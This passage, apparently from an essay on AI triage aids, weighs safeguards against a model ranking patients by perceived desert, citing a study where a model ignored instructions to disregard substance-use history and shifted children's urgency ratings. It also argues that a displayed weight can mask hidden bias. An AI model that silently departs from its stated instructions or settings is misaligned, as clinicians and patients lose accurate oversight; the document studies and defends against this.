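| Locked instructions | Unauthorised changes to the text | A model that doesn't follow the text |
| A rule-based check on the output | A less urgent patient going first | Ties, and urgency ratings that are already biased |
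| Logging and review | Changes and patterns, after the event | Small effects, and what the aid would have done without the blame |

The study by Aljohani and colleagues shows the limits of locked instructions. They told every model to ignore a list of facts, including any history of substance use. When they added a phrase about an active substance use disorder, the untrained version of Qwen 2.5 7B still changed its rating of the child's urgency in 26% of cases, including 20% where it rated the child less urgent. A phrase saying that there was no such history also led it to rate the child less urgent in 11% of cases, so part of the effect comes from adding any phrase at all. In the version trained on triage cases, the phrase about a disorder changed only 8% of ratings, mostly towards greater urgency. Training may therefore work better than an instruction, though results for children may not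 hold for adults.

A rule-based check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. A separate program could calculate urgency from vital signs and block any ranking that put a clearly less urgent patient first. Blame is most likely to matter in ties, which the program wouldn't address unless it settled them itself, by arrival time or at random. If the language model supplied the urgency ratings, the program would enforce any bias in them.

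A log records how the aid triaged a patient based on the notes about him. To learn whether blame in the notes affected the result, reviewers would have to run the case again without it. The aid's own explanation can't replace this test, which reviewers could run every month on a sample of real cases.

### Is a visible setting easier to inspect?

Someone could use all of this to argue for keeping the setting, because if models may count desert anyway, a visible setting seems better than a hidden tendency. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* provides some support, though it studied missed emergencies, not desert. The researchers asked models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. They used the answers to calculate how much worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. For example, a model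 that sends in everyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency is acting as if a missed one were ten times as bad. With no stated priority, this ratio varied widely across 18 configurations, and clinicians couldn't easily have predicted it.

That supports measuring and displaying the weight, but not letting clinicians change it. Adding a visible setting also leaves any hidden bias in place. If a model is already biased against drinkers, a clinician who sets merit at 0.1 may get the effect of 0.2 while the screen still shows 0.1.

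A visible control fixed at zero answers the argument if the aid actually gives no weight to whether patients deserve care, and isn't just instructed to give it none. The aid would have to pass the matched-pair audit with the hospital's own model and style of notes, and pass again after every update. Users would have to be prevented from changing the weight, and the hospital would have to publish the result, including the highest rate of reversals the audit couldn't rule out. Without an audit, displaying a zero could be worse than displaying nothing, because a nurse who noticed that the aid kept ranking drinkers last would have reason to assume the cause was medical.
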